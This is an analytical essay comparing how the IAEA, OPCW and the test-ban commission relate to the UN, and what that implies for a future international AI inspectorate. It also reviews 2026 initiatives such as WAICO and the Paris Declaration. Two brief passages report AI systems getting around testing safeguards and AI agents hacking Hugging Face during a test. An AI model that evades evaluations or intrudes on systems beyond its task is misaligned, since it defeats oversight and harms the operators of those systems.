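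The OPCW began work before it had an agreement with the UN. Its member states opened their first Conference in The Hague on 6 May 1997, a week after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *CWC Conference* (1997) reported. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan addressed the meeting. Later that month, the General Assembly took up the OPCW's relationship with the UN at the request of the Netherlands, the OPCW's host country, according to a United Nations summary.

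In its resolution *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (22 May 1997), the UN General Assembly invited the Secretary-General to negotiate an agreement with the OPCW's Director-General. The resolution also dealt with a more urgent matter: OPCW inspectors needed the UN laissez-passer, a travel document that the UN issues to its own officials. Inspectors who travel on national passports may have to wait for visas, and a government can use the delay to hide violations. Blix complained in his 1994 speech that states that had accepted IAEA inspections still made inspectors apply for visas.

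The Assembly considered the travel document "essential to the prompt and effective functioning" of the OPCW, so it authorized the Secretary-General to make a temporary arrangement "as a matter of urgency", before the two sides had negotiated anything else. The arrangement covered only members of inspection teams, and the document was valid only where states parties recognized it. Still, the OPCW, which later insisted on the word "independent", needed a UN service to do its main job promptly.

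The full agreement took much longer. In October 1997 the Director-General spoke to the Assembly's disarmament committee (Bustani, 1997, *Statement by José Mauricio Bustani, Director-General of the OPCW*), three years before he had a written right to take part in its meetings. The OPCW's Conference endorsed a draft only in July 1999, and another 14 months passed before the Executive Council recommended a final text and let Bustani sign it. He and the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, Louise Fréchette, signed it in October 2000. Both sides applied the agreement provisionally from that day, so the OPCW Conference could look at how it was working before approving it.

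When the agreement entered into force in October 2001, the OPCW had existed for almost four and a half years, and its inspectors had been working under the Convention, which obliges member states to admit them. A verification body can therefore start work before it has a relationship agreement. The delay may even have helped the OPCW in the negotiations, because it was already functioning and already had the travel documents it most needed. But those documents depended on goodwill in the Assembly, and a body with powerful opponents there might have had to send its inspectors out on national passports.

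### A body that prepares another organization

The test-ban commission got its agreement much faster. Its members called for one in April 1999, the Assembly invited the Secretary-General to negotiate it in December, and the two sides had a finished text by the following May, according to a note by the Secretary-General (United Nations, 2000). In October 1999, six months after the members' request, the United States Senate voted against ratifying the treaty. The vote came too late to explain the request, but it made the commission more likely to have to last for many years.

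The CTBTO noted that the agreement was the UN's first with a body preparing for another international organization. The OPCW's preparatory commission, which had 78 staff by the end of 1993, worked without such an agreement. The test-ban commission had more use for one because it was preparing a network of monitoring facilities in about 89 countries. In its statement, it called the UN travel document particularly important for this work.

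A resolution of the signatory states gives the commission its legal status and its tasks. Some of those tasks prepare for a successor organization. According to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the commission must arrange the first Conference of the States Parties, including a draft agenda and rules of procedure, and plan the staffing of the future secretariat. In their agreement, the commission and the UN also promise to cooperate when the Secretary-General convenes that Conference, or meetings of ratifying states on how to bring the treaty into force sooner.

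The commission lacks the powers that the future CTBTO would have to act on its data. If a member requested an on-site inspection, the CTBTO's Executive Council could approve it with at least 30 of its 51 votes. Johnson explains that the inspectors would have to reach the site within a week of the request. They could stay for 60 days, and the Council could extend the inspection by up to 70 more. The CTBTO could also penalize a state that made a frivolous or abusive request, and suspend the membership rights of a state that broke the treaty. The commission can do none of this because the treaty's detailed obligations bind states only once it is in force. Until then, a signatory has only a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

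None of the agreement's 17 articles provides for its transfer to the CTBTO. The agreement is between the UN and the commission, which is made up of the treaty's signatories. Under the treaty text reproduced by PacLII, an online library of Pacific law, the CTBTO would be made up of the states parties, the smaller group of states that had ratified the treaty. It is safer to assume that the CTBTO would need the UN's consent to take over the agreement, or would have to negotiate its own.

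The CTBTO would probably want a new text anyway, since the present one has no clause on bringing violations to the UN. The UN and the commission could still prevent a gap by amending the agreement in advance, which requires only the approval of the Assembly and the commission. If an AI body began as a preparatory commission, its founders could avoid the question by naming the commission's successor in the first agreement.

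Provisional status also arguably leaves a body vulnerable. The signatories created the commission by resolution and could presumably end it the same way. Governments that have lost interest in the treaty have less reason to pay for its monitoring system, and the commission has no inspection power to compensate if a host country switches off a station. Tibor Tóth, then the commission's Executive Secretary, wrote in a comment at the front of Johnson's book that the treaty had been "a hostage of fortune" for too long.

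The commission has done better than this argument suggests. When North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, only about 60 per cent of the monitoring system was ready, yet 20 stations detected the explosion. But the commission could not send inspectors to the test site. The CTBTO would have that power, but the treaty cannot enter into force until North Korea ratifies it.

The commission would remain exposed even with a closer tie to the UN, since the General Assembly cannot make the nine states whose ratification is still needed ratify the treaty. The agreement gives the commission firmer legal standing, because the UN has accepted in writing that the commission is an international organization able to make agreements. But the agreement does not stop the commission's members from cutting its budget before the treaty enters into force.

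## Competing views on how an international AI body should relate to the United Nations

The founders of an AI body could copy the IAEA's close tie to the UN, copy the looser one that the OPCW negotiated, or begin outside the UN, as governments did with several AI arrangements in 2026. Each option has supporters, but most of them have written far more about what the body should do than about how it should relate to the UN, so one sometimes has to infer what link they would want.

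### An agency closely tied to the UN

The phrase "an IAEA for AI" became common in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most capable AI systems. This international authority would be able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They did not mention the UN. They chose the IAEA as a model because it has inspectors, and the OPCW would have served them just as well.

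ThePrint reported that in July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council he backed calls by some states for a UN body on AI, and named three possible models. The three have different legal positions. The IAEA is a related organization, while the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets technical standards for air travel, is a specialized agency. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two UN bodies set up in 1988 to assess research, has no treaty of its own and does not carry out inspections. A government could therefore agree with Guterres without having decided whether the new body should have a treaty or inspectors.

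In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, imagined an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would coordinate national regulation and enforce a few global red lines. He argued that harmful AI systems would not stay within one jurisdiction, and that only states had the public authority to control them.

Guterres's argument is mostly about membership. He told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Few countries have companies that build the most advanced models. If those few designed the organization, the others would probably have little say in it, but they would have a say in the General Assembly, as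 smaller states did on the draft IAEA Statute in 1955.

A tie to the UN would also help with states that stay outside the treaty. A developer could move its computers to one of these states, but that state would still have to obey the Security Council. The Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most capable AI systems on 23 September 2026. France, which presided, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's remit, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Council's authority over states outside the treaty is a good reason for an AI body to have some link to it, but a weaker reason for a close link, because the OPCW can bring cases to the Council without one.

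The UN's advisers were more cautious than Guterres. In October 2023 he set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members served in a personal capacity. Their final report, the United Nations' *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), known in English as *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments, but not an agency. The advisers thought states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

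Guterres seems to think this point is close. In Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked governments to agree by 2027 on a multilateral framework for AI risks, backed by independent and credible oversight. The Brussels Times' report of the speech, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), mentions no legal form, duty to report to UN organs or rules on access to information. He leaves office at the end of 2026, and one candidate to succeed him has called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

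Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Software is indeed easier to copy and hide than uranium, but an AI body would face this difficulty with or without a UN link, so it isn't an argument against a close tie.

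### An independent treaty organization

The best argument for an independent organization is that governments would probably be more willing to accept its inspections. Inspectors at an AI company might need access to a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model. A government might allow this if all the organization's members had accepted the same visits, but would probably be less willing if the organization also answered to UN organs in which most states had nothing to inspect. Governments had a similar concern when they declined to put the IAEA in charge of the test ban. The OPCW is also a practical precedent, since most leading AI developers are private companies and OPCW inspectors have visited private chemical plants since the late 1990s.

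An independent organization could also have its own means of enforcement. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, as meeting agreed standards of oversight. Members would refuse to import goods whose production relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialized chips to them. They could impose these restrictions under their own trade laws, without a Security Council vote. The proposal borrows from two UN specialized agencies, for aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which is outside the UN, so its models do not settle how closely an AI body should be linked to the UN.

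Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, argues that the UN should have taken on the regulation of AI under its Charter, and that others are trying to take over this role because it did not.

China has gone furthest in doing so. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with Guterres attending. The agreement describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South, the poorer countries that fear missing the benefits of AI. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam were among the other states that signed in the following weeks, according to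 Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

WAICO's formal link to the UN is weak. In his article-by-article review of the agreement, Magliveras lists two relevant functions: promoting "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework" and cooperating with other international organizations. He mentions no duty to report to a UN organ, no relationship agreement and no rule on confidential information, and neither does the ministry. WAICO could still negotiate a relationship agreement later, as the OPCW did.

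WAICO may instead influence the UN. Magliveras notes a suggestion that China will use WAICO to shape discussions at the UN. He asks how the UN could exclude WAICO from its deliberations if WAICO had already produced binding principles. WAICO's founders may therefore value independence because it would let them agree on a position before bringing it to the UN.

Under the world AI cooperation agreement, a Council of all members makes decisions by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the members. Because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, two states could at first meet and decide for the whole organization. China was the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (10 November 2026).

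WAICO is not a verification body, however. Its functions include matching the supply of AI with demand, helping members build technical capacity and aligning their technical standards. It deals only with civilian AI, and Magliveras mentions no inspectors. WAICO shows that a determined host can get dozens of states to sign a treaty quickly, but it is not evidence that those states would let one another inspect their laboratories.

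A draft treaty published a few months earlier would require far more of its members. Under Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), no party may develop or seek to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Only parties may carry out activities that require international supervision to be acceptable, or own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised their use. Parties must also assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to stop such development in states that have not joined.

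This last duty goes beyond the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the drafters acknowledge. They argue that the world cannot let a breakout to superintelligence happen "even once", wherever it occurs. Article I leaves the task to the parties and names no UN organ. The parties could impose trade restrictions on their own, but the UN Charter forbids them to use force against a non-party unless the Security Council authorizes it or they can claim self-defence. Even an organization built entirely around its own members might therefore need the Council to stop a breakout in a non-party state.

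### A body begun outside the UN by a few states

Governments that prefer to start with a small group of states can argue that most of the work could begin once a few states agree, because the leading AI companies are concentrated in a handful of countries, above all the United States and China. Those countries could warn each other about dangerous systems without waiting for all 193 UN members, and fewer people would see any secrets they shared. Other states could join later.

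Small groups of governments have started international bodies before. Eight governments drafted the first version of the IAEA Statute. The G7, a group of rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set rules against money laundering. The task force has no treaty, but many countries outside its membership follow its standards, partly because banks avoid countries on its public lists.

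The United States has been the most outspoken opponent of a universal body. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at a UN debate that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios (2025). A year later he told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the NYU Center on International Cooperation reported.

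He did not object to all cooperation. Two days after that meeting, the White House announced that the United States and China would open a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Officials had also discussed early warnings of potential threats. The reported terms do not include an organization, inspectors or a role for the UN. The two governments probably found the channel easy to accept because each decides what to tell the other.

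A larger group of governments wants a more formal arrangement. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. One reason, according to their appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

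Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) described the possible institution as "UN-backed". The phrase is as vague as "a UN agency for AI", and a government could sign the appeal while holding almost any view of how the institution should relate to the UN.

Some of the same governments took a smaller step in Paris on 9 November. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It is a diplomatic statement and creates no organization. The signatories promise common methods for evaluating models and a shared repository of results. They also see value in faster reports of serious incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

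The Paris signatories cite the Security Council's September meeting among the efforts they are building on, but they do not commit to reporting to the Council or any other UN organ. They will publish only the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations. National authorities would oversee compliance with safety standards, and developers would support independent evaluation "where appropriate".

The main weakness of starting small is that a coalition without the United States and China cannot check most of the world's leading AI developers. Neither government signed, and neither did any Chinese company. Such a coalition can still develop methods and habits of cooperation that a later body could take over. The channel between Washington and Beijing includes the countries that matter most, but it gives everyone else no say. The NYU Center on International Cooperation suggests that these efforts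 might eventually come together in the UN's universal processes, which is roughly what a light link would mean in practice.

### What exists in late 2026

No international body has the power to inspect an AI developer. In August 2026 Magliveras found no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI. Appeals have been made since then, but governments have not announced negotiations to create a body with inspection powers. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, but only as the regulator of the European market.

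| Arrangement | Participants | Work | Link to the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | Assesses research | Created by the General Assembly |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | Discussion | Created by the General Assembly |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | Technical cooperation and common standards | Independent, with a stated aim of "convergence" |
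| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Evaluation methods and incident reporting | No formal link |
| US–China channel | Two governments | Communication about AI incidents | No formal link |

The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. A July draft of their terms, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), limited both to the non-military domain. An inspectorate under the same limit could not inspect military laboratories.

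The panel may review existing research and publish its conclusions, but it may not prescribe policy. It cannot enter a laboratory or require a company to hand over data. Its first thematic brief, in September 2026, concerned AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. During a test that OpenAI started, such agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the panel found several known risk factors present together in a real system. The panel could warn governments about the case, but it could not order OpenAI to make changes.

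The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where participants can talk and share experience but cannot make binding decisions. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists the safe development of AI, the lack of capacity in poorer countries and the compatibility of national rules among its subjects. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

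The Dialogue could still help governments prepare for a stronger body. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that governments use it to develop a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. An AI inspectorate would need such a framework, since inspectors have to know what they are testing for. Governments at the UN are also paying more attention to AI. In the General Assembly's general debate of September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned it, compared with five in 2022.

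### The questions on which the views part

Views also differ on who should decide what the body reports. Supporters of a close tie to the UN would expect the body to report regularly to UN organs and to be obliged to pass on serious breaches. In an independent organization, the members' own governing organ would decide whether a case was serious enough to report. In an arrangement like the US–China channel, each government decides for itself, and a government that has caused an incident has a reason to keep quiet.

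**UN access to confidential information**

An AI inspectorate might hold model weights, details of unfixed security flaws, and tests that developers could cheat on if they saw them in advance. Guterres's demand for credible oversight implies that outsiders can see enough to judge the inspectors' work. The Paris signatories would publish only non-sensitive information, but they have not agreed on who decides what is sensitive.

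AI company leaders can address the Security Council, but only by invitation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the Council in 2023, and Sam Altman was due to do so in September 2026, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). No international AI inspectorate exists yet. If an AI body were created, a relationship agreement with the United Nations could give its head a standing right to attend the Council, which a coalition without a legal identity would find hard to obtain.

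If the body were part of the UN, the General Assembly would control its budget. A treaty organization's members fund it themselves and can also underfund it. WAICO may also accept contributions from companies and individuals if its Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. If a body inspected AI companies, taking money from them would be hard to defend.

An AI body that could enforce its rules only through the Security Council could do little about the United States or China, which have most of the leading AI developers and can each veto action against themselves. Trager and colleagues would instead rely on trade restrictions, which no permanent member can veto, although countries that depend on American or Chinese technology might hesitate to impose them.

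## Reporting: what must be told to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and who decides

The IAEA already has the kind of duty to report breaches that supporters of a close tie to the United Nations would want for an AI body, but the duty is less strict than it sounds. The Agency's Board of Governors found Iran in breach in June 2025 and waited almost 15 months before reporting the breach to the Security Council. In a speech to the Board, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the governments that proposed the report said that reporting was mandatory and went through the five meetings at which the Board had put it off.

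### What each agreement requires

| | IAEA (1957) | OPCW (2000) | Test-ban commission (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reports | Shall report to the General Assembly at each regular session | Will report regularly to the Assembly and the Security Council, "as appropriate" | Shall keep the UN informed; may send reports to its principal organs |
| Urgent notices | Shall notify the Security Council when a question within its competence arises | Shall bring cases of "particular gravity and urgency" to the Assembly and the Security Council | No clause |
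| Reports of breaches | Shall report any non-compliance to the Security Council and the Assembly | Shall bring cases of "particular gravity" to both | No clause |
| Who decides on a breach | Board of Governors | Executive Council if urgent, otherwise the Conference of the States Parties | Nobody |
| Channel | None named | Through the Secretary-General | Through the Secretary-General |

Routine reports cause little trouble. The Assembly debates the IAEA's annual report and takes note of it. It then has the Secretary-General send the record of the debate to the Director General, as it did with the report for 2005, according to the United Nations' *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Under the Statute of the IAEA, the General Conference approves the reports that the agreement with the UN requires, but not reports of non-compliance. A majority of the Agency's 182 members therefore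 cannot hold up a report of non-compliance once the Board has decided to make one.

The OPCW's Director-General has less freedom to report than the IAEA's. Under the agreement that the UN General Assembly approved in 2001, he reports to the Assembly and the Security Council only "as duly mandated by the Executive Council", a condition that the IAEA's agreement does not contain.

An urgent notice from the IAEA can concern any question that arises in connection with the Agency's work and falls within the Security Council's competence, even if no one has broken a rule. When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Director General Rafael Grossi reported the military operation to the Board and the Security Council the same day, as he recalled in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

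The OPCW's urgent route covers only doubts about a member's compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the OPCW's agreement with the UN, the Director-General also passes the decision and the investigation report to the Secretary-General if the Executive Council decides to send extra help to a member that has suffered or fears a chemical attack. If the Conference takes measures against a violator, the Director-General informs the General Assembly and the Security Council, on the Conference's instructions.

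The IAEA must report "any case of non-compliance", however small, while the OPCW must report only grave cases. The OPCW will therefore not report a member to the Security Council for filing a declaration late, even though doing so breaches the Convention.

The test-ban commission's agreement, in the text before the UN General Assembly in 2000, has no clause on breaches. Article V of the treaty has one for the future CTBTO. Under that clause, the CTBTO's Conference, or its Executive Council in an urgent case, "may" bring a matter to the attention of the United Nations. The clause does not require a report or name the UN organ that should receive it.

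None of the agreements lets the UN decide whether a breach has occurred. In May 1957 the committee negotiating for the UN avoided naming the part of the IAEA that would report one. The French delegate said the report could come from the Board or the General Conference, and Hammarskjöld considered the choice an internal matter for the Agency, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirtieth Meeting (Closed)* (1957). The final agreement settles the point by referring to Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, which gives the task to the Board.

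### How a finding travels to New York

Article XII.C lays down the IAEA's procedure:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes their report to the Board.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred.
4. The Board calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith".
5. The Board reports it to all the Agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

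The Board needs only a majority of the members present and voting to report non-compliance. Two-thirds of the members, or 24 of the 35, must be present, and abstentions don't count as votes. The Statute doesn't define non-compliance or set a deadline for reporting it.

The standard text of the safeguards agreements that states conclude under the Non-Proliferation Treaty adds a second ground for a report. If the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material, it "may" report to the UN in the same way, but must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. A report on this ground is therefore optional, whereas the Statute requires one when the Board finds non-compliance.

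The OPCW's procedure is clearest for a short-notice inspection that one member requests of another, though no member has yet requested one. The inspectors give their preliminary findings to the Director-General within 72 hours of returning to base, and he sends them to both states and the Executive Council. A final report follows within 30 days of the inspection. The Council then reviews whether the inspected state broke the Convention.

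Under Article VIII(36) of the Convention, the Executive Council consults the state and can ask it to fix the problem by a set date. If that is not enough, the Council can inform all member states or take the matter to the Conference. In a case of particular gravity and urgency, it must bring the matter "directly" to the General Assembly and the Security Council, without waiting for the Conference. That decision needs two-thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes out of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If a case is grave but not urgent, Article XII(4) requires the Conference to refer it. The Conference first seeks consensus, and if there is none after 24 hours, it can decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. The Secretary-General then passes the case on, and the agreement gives him no right to withhold it.

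The OPCW's bar is much higher than the IAEA's. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, and the decision received 29 votes, one more than the minimum. If the IAEA Board had to decide in the same way, it would need 24 votes out of 35. Only one of its contested decisions on Iran and Syria would have passed:

| Date | Decision of the IAEA Board | For | Against | Abstaining | 24 votes? |
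|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Iran found in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | No |
| February 2006 | Iran reported | 27 | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| June 2011 | Syria found in non-compliance and reported | 17 | 6 | 11 | No |
| June 2025 | Iran found in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | No |
| June 2026 | Finding on Iran recalled, report still deferred | 21 | 3 | 10 | No |
| September 2026 | Iran reported | 23 | 3 | 8 | No |

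The comparison is a little unfair, because some governments that abstained knew the decision would pass without them and might have voted for it if their votes had mattered. Still, the September 2026 report would have failed by one vote. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) says that the Board member that did not vote at all had lost its right to vote because it was behind on its contributions.

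The CTBTO would have a similar rule. Its Executive Council would need 34 of 51 votes to bring an urgent case to the UN, four more than the 30 it would need to send inspectors.

### The choice inside a mandatory duty

The IAEA Board is obliged to report a state to the UN only once it has found non-compliance, and nothing requires it to make that finding. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated a little plutonium in the 1980s. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find non-compliance, so it did not report the case. South Korea had cooperated and the quantities were tiny. But in 1992 the Board had reported Romania over about 100 milligrams of plutonium, at the request of Romania's new government, which wanted to expose what the old one had done.

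The Convention does not define "particular gravity", which gives the OPCW's organs even more discretion. The Executive Council could agree that a member had broken the Convention and still decide that the case was not grave enough to report to the United Nations, or that it was grave but could wait for the Conference.

The Board's choice of when to report is harder to reconcile with the Statute, under which the Board "shall report" non-compliance it has found. The Statute sets no deadline for reporting, and the Board has treated this as permission to wait, twice in the case of Iran.

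### Iran, 2003 to 2006

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. By November 2003 the Director General had reported that Iran had for many years concealed work on enriching uranium and separating plutonium. The Board deplored these "failures and breaches" but avoided the word "non-compliance". Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and a finding of non-compliance would have required the Board to report Iran to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

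The talks broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas used for enrichment. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance, based on breaches it had known about since the report of November 2003. It also found that Iran's record of concealment raised questions within the Security Council's competence, which is the ground for an urgent notice. The Board put off deciding the "timing and content" of its report to the Council.

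In January 2006 Iran broke the Agency's seals at the Natanz enrichment plant. On 4 February the Board asked the Director General to report to the Security Council, with Russia and China voting in favour. The permanent members had agreed beforehand that the Council would take no action until March.

The report changed Iran's legal position. The Board had asked Iran to suspend enrichment, but Iran could treat the request as voluntary. In July 2006 the Security Council made suspension compulsory, and in December it imposed the first of several rounds of sanctions. Iran answered the Board's report by ending the wider inspections it had been allowing voluntarily, and it never fully complied with the Council's resolutions. The sanctions stayed in place until the 2015 nuclear deal suspended them, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

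### Iran, 2025 and 2026

The present case began in 2019 with traces of uranium at places that Iran had never declared. Iran did not give the Agency a credible explanation, and on 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Since then Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged sites. Before the attacks, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The Agency has not been able to verify what happened to this material.

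The Board was still delaying its report, to give Iran time to change course, when UN sanctions returned in September 2025. They were the most serious UN penalty Iran faced, and they returned by a separate route that the Council had created in 2015. Any party to the nuclear deal could complain that Iran was not keeping to it, and sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained, and the Council did not adopt the resolution to keep sanctions lifted, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

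In November 2025 the Board called on Iran to apply safeguards fully and account for its enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling an arrangement for resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A new war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026.

On 10 June 2026 the Board recalled its finding of a year earlier. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) also records the Board's view that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. The Board now had both grounds for a report, but it postponed the report and, as in 2005, left its "timing and content" open.

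The IAEA Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, with Russia, China and Niger against. The Board asked Director General Grossi to send the Security Council and the General Assembly the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

The report has not yet led to new measures. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored the sanctions, although 11 of the 15 Council members voted for it. Russia argued that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue when its 2015 resolution expired in October 2025, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The General Assembly met on 1 October to examine the veto.

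The Council discussed the report at a meeting on Iran on 27 October. Russia disputed the meeting's legality, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality of nuclear meeting*, 2026). Grossi asked Iran at the meeting for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Three weeks later he told the Board that inspectors had visited only one site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

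### Libya and Syria

Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up a secret nuclear weapons programme and invited inspectors in. In March 2004 the Board found that Libya had been in non-compliance and asked the Director General to report this to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Board created this category, which is not in the Statute, so that it could meet its duty to report without punishing a government that had confessed. In April 2004 the Council's president welcomed Libya's decision to give up the programme.

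In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert. Syria did not admit that it was a reactor, but in May 2011 the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been an undeclared one. The IAEA's Board reported Syria to the Security Council the next month, with only 17 votes in favour. The Council discussed the case once in private and took no action.

Russia's and China's votes in the Board have been a good predictor of what the Council does. Both countries supported the 2006 report on Iran, and sanctions followed. They opposed the reports on Syria in 2011 and on Iran in 2026, and the Council has taken no measures in response to either. The seriousness of the breach is a less reliable predictor, since the Syrian report concerned a secret reactor, which is about as grave a violation as a state can commit short of building a bomb.

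### North Korea's nuclear tests

North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The test-ban commission's stations recorded all of them, and its data centre sent member states the first automatic estimates of place, time and size within hours. In 2013, 55 days after that year's test, a station in Japan detected radioactive xenon, which helped confirm that the explosion had been nuclear. The commission informed its members and the public, but it has no power to formally report a breach to the Security Council and never did so.

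The lack of a referral clause did little harm when North Korea tested nuclear weapons. The Council met quickly after each test and then imposed or tightened sanctions, using what governments already knew. But North Korea announced its tests, so nobody had to prove they had happened. A state that secretly tested a small device and called it an earthquake or a mining blast would be harder to deal with, because the commission could not declare the event a nuclear test.

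The Council adopted Resolution 2310, its main resolution on the test ban, on 23 September 2016, two weeks after North Korea's fifth nuclear test. Fourteen members voted for it and Egypt abstained. The resolution urged states to ratify the treaty and to refrain from testing. It also invited the commission's secretariat to report within 180 days on the money and other support that member states had given to the monitoring system. That report was to go to the member states, not the Council. Even in this resolution, the Council did not ask the commission to report on any state's compliance.

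### Does a duty to report help or harm?

The main argument for a duty to report is that a report gives a technical finding more force. The Board could only ask Iran to stop enriching uranium in 2005, while the Council could order it to stop a year later. A duty also helps governments that want to support a report but fear offending the accused state, since they can answer that the Statute requires it. The sponsors of the September 2026 resolution used this argument when they presented the resolution as a way to meet the Board's own obligation. It received 23 votes, up from 19 in June 2025, but the argument may not explain the increase, because some of the Board's members had changed and Iran had given other governments plenty of reasons to lose patience.

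Publicity matters most when the Council is deadlocked. A report under Article XII.C also goes to the General Assembly and to all the Agency's members, so a permanent member that blocks sanctions cannot keep the finding secret. It isn't clear how much such publicity worries a government that is already at war and under sanctions.

Russia, China and Iran disagreed in a joint statement on 9 September 2026, arguing that the report lacked a legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". An Iranian spokesman added that the Board had ignored the American and Israeli attacks, which Iran considers the main reason inspectors cannot reach the sites. Russia and China are in a weak position to argue for keeping such cases out of the Council, since both voted to send it Iran's file in 2006.

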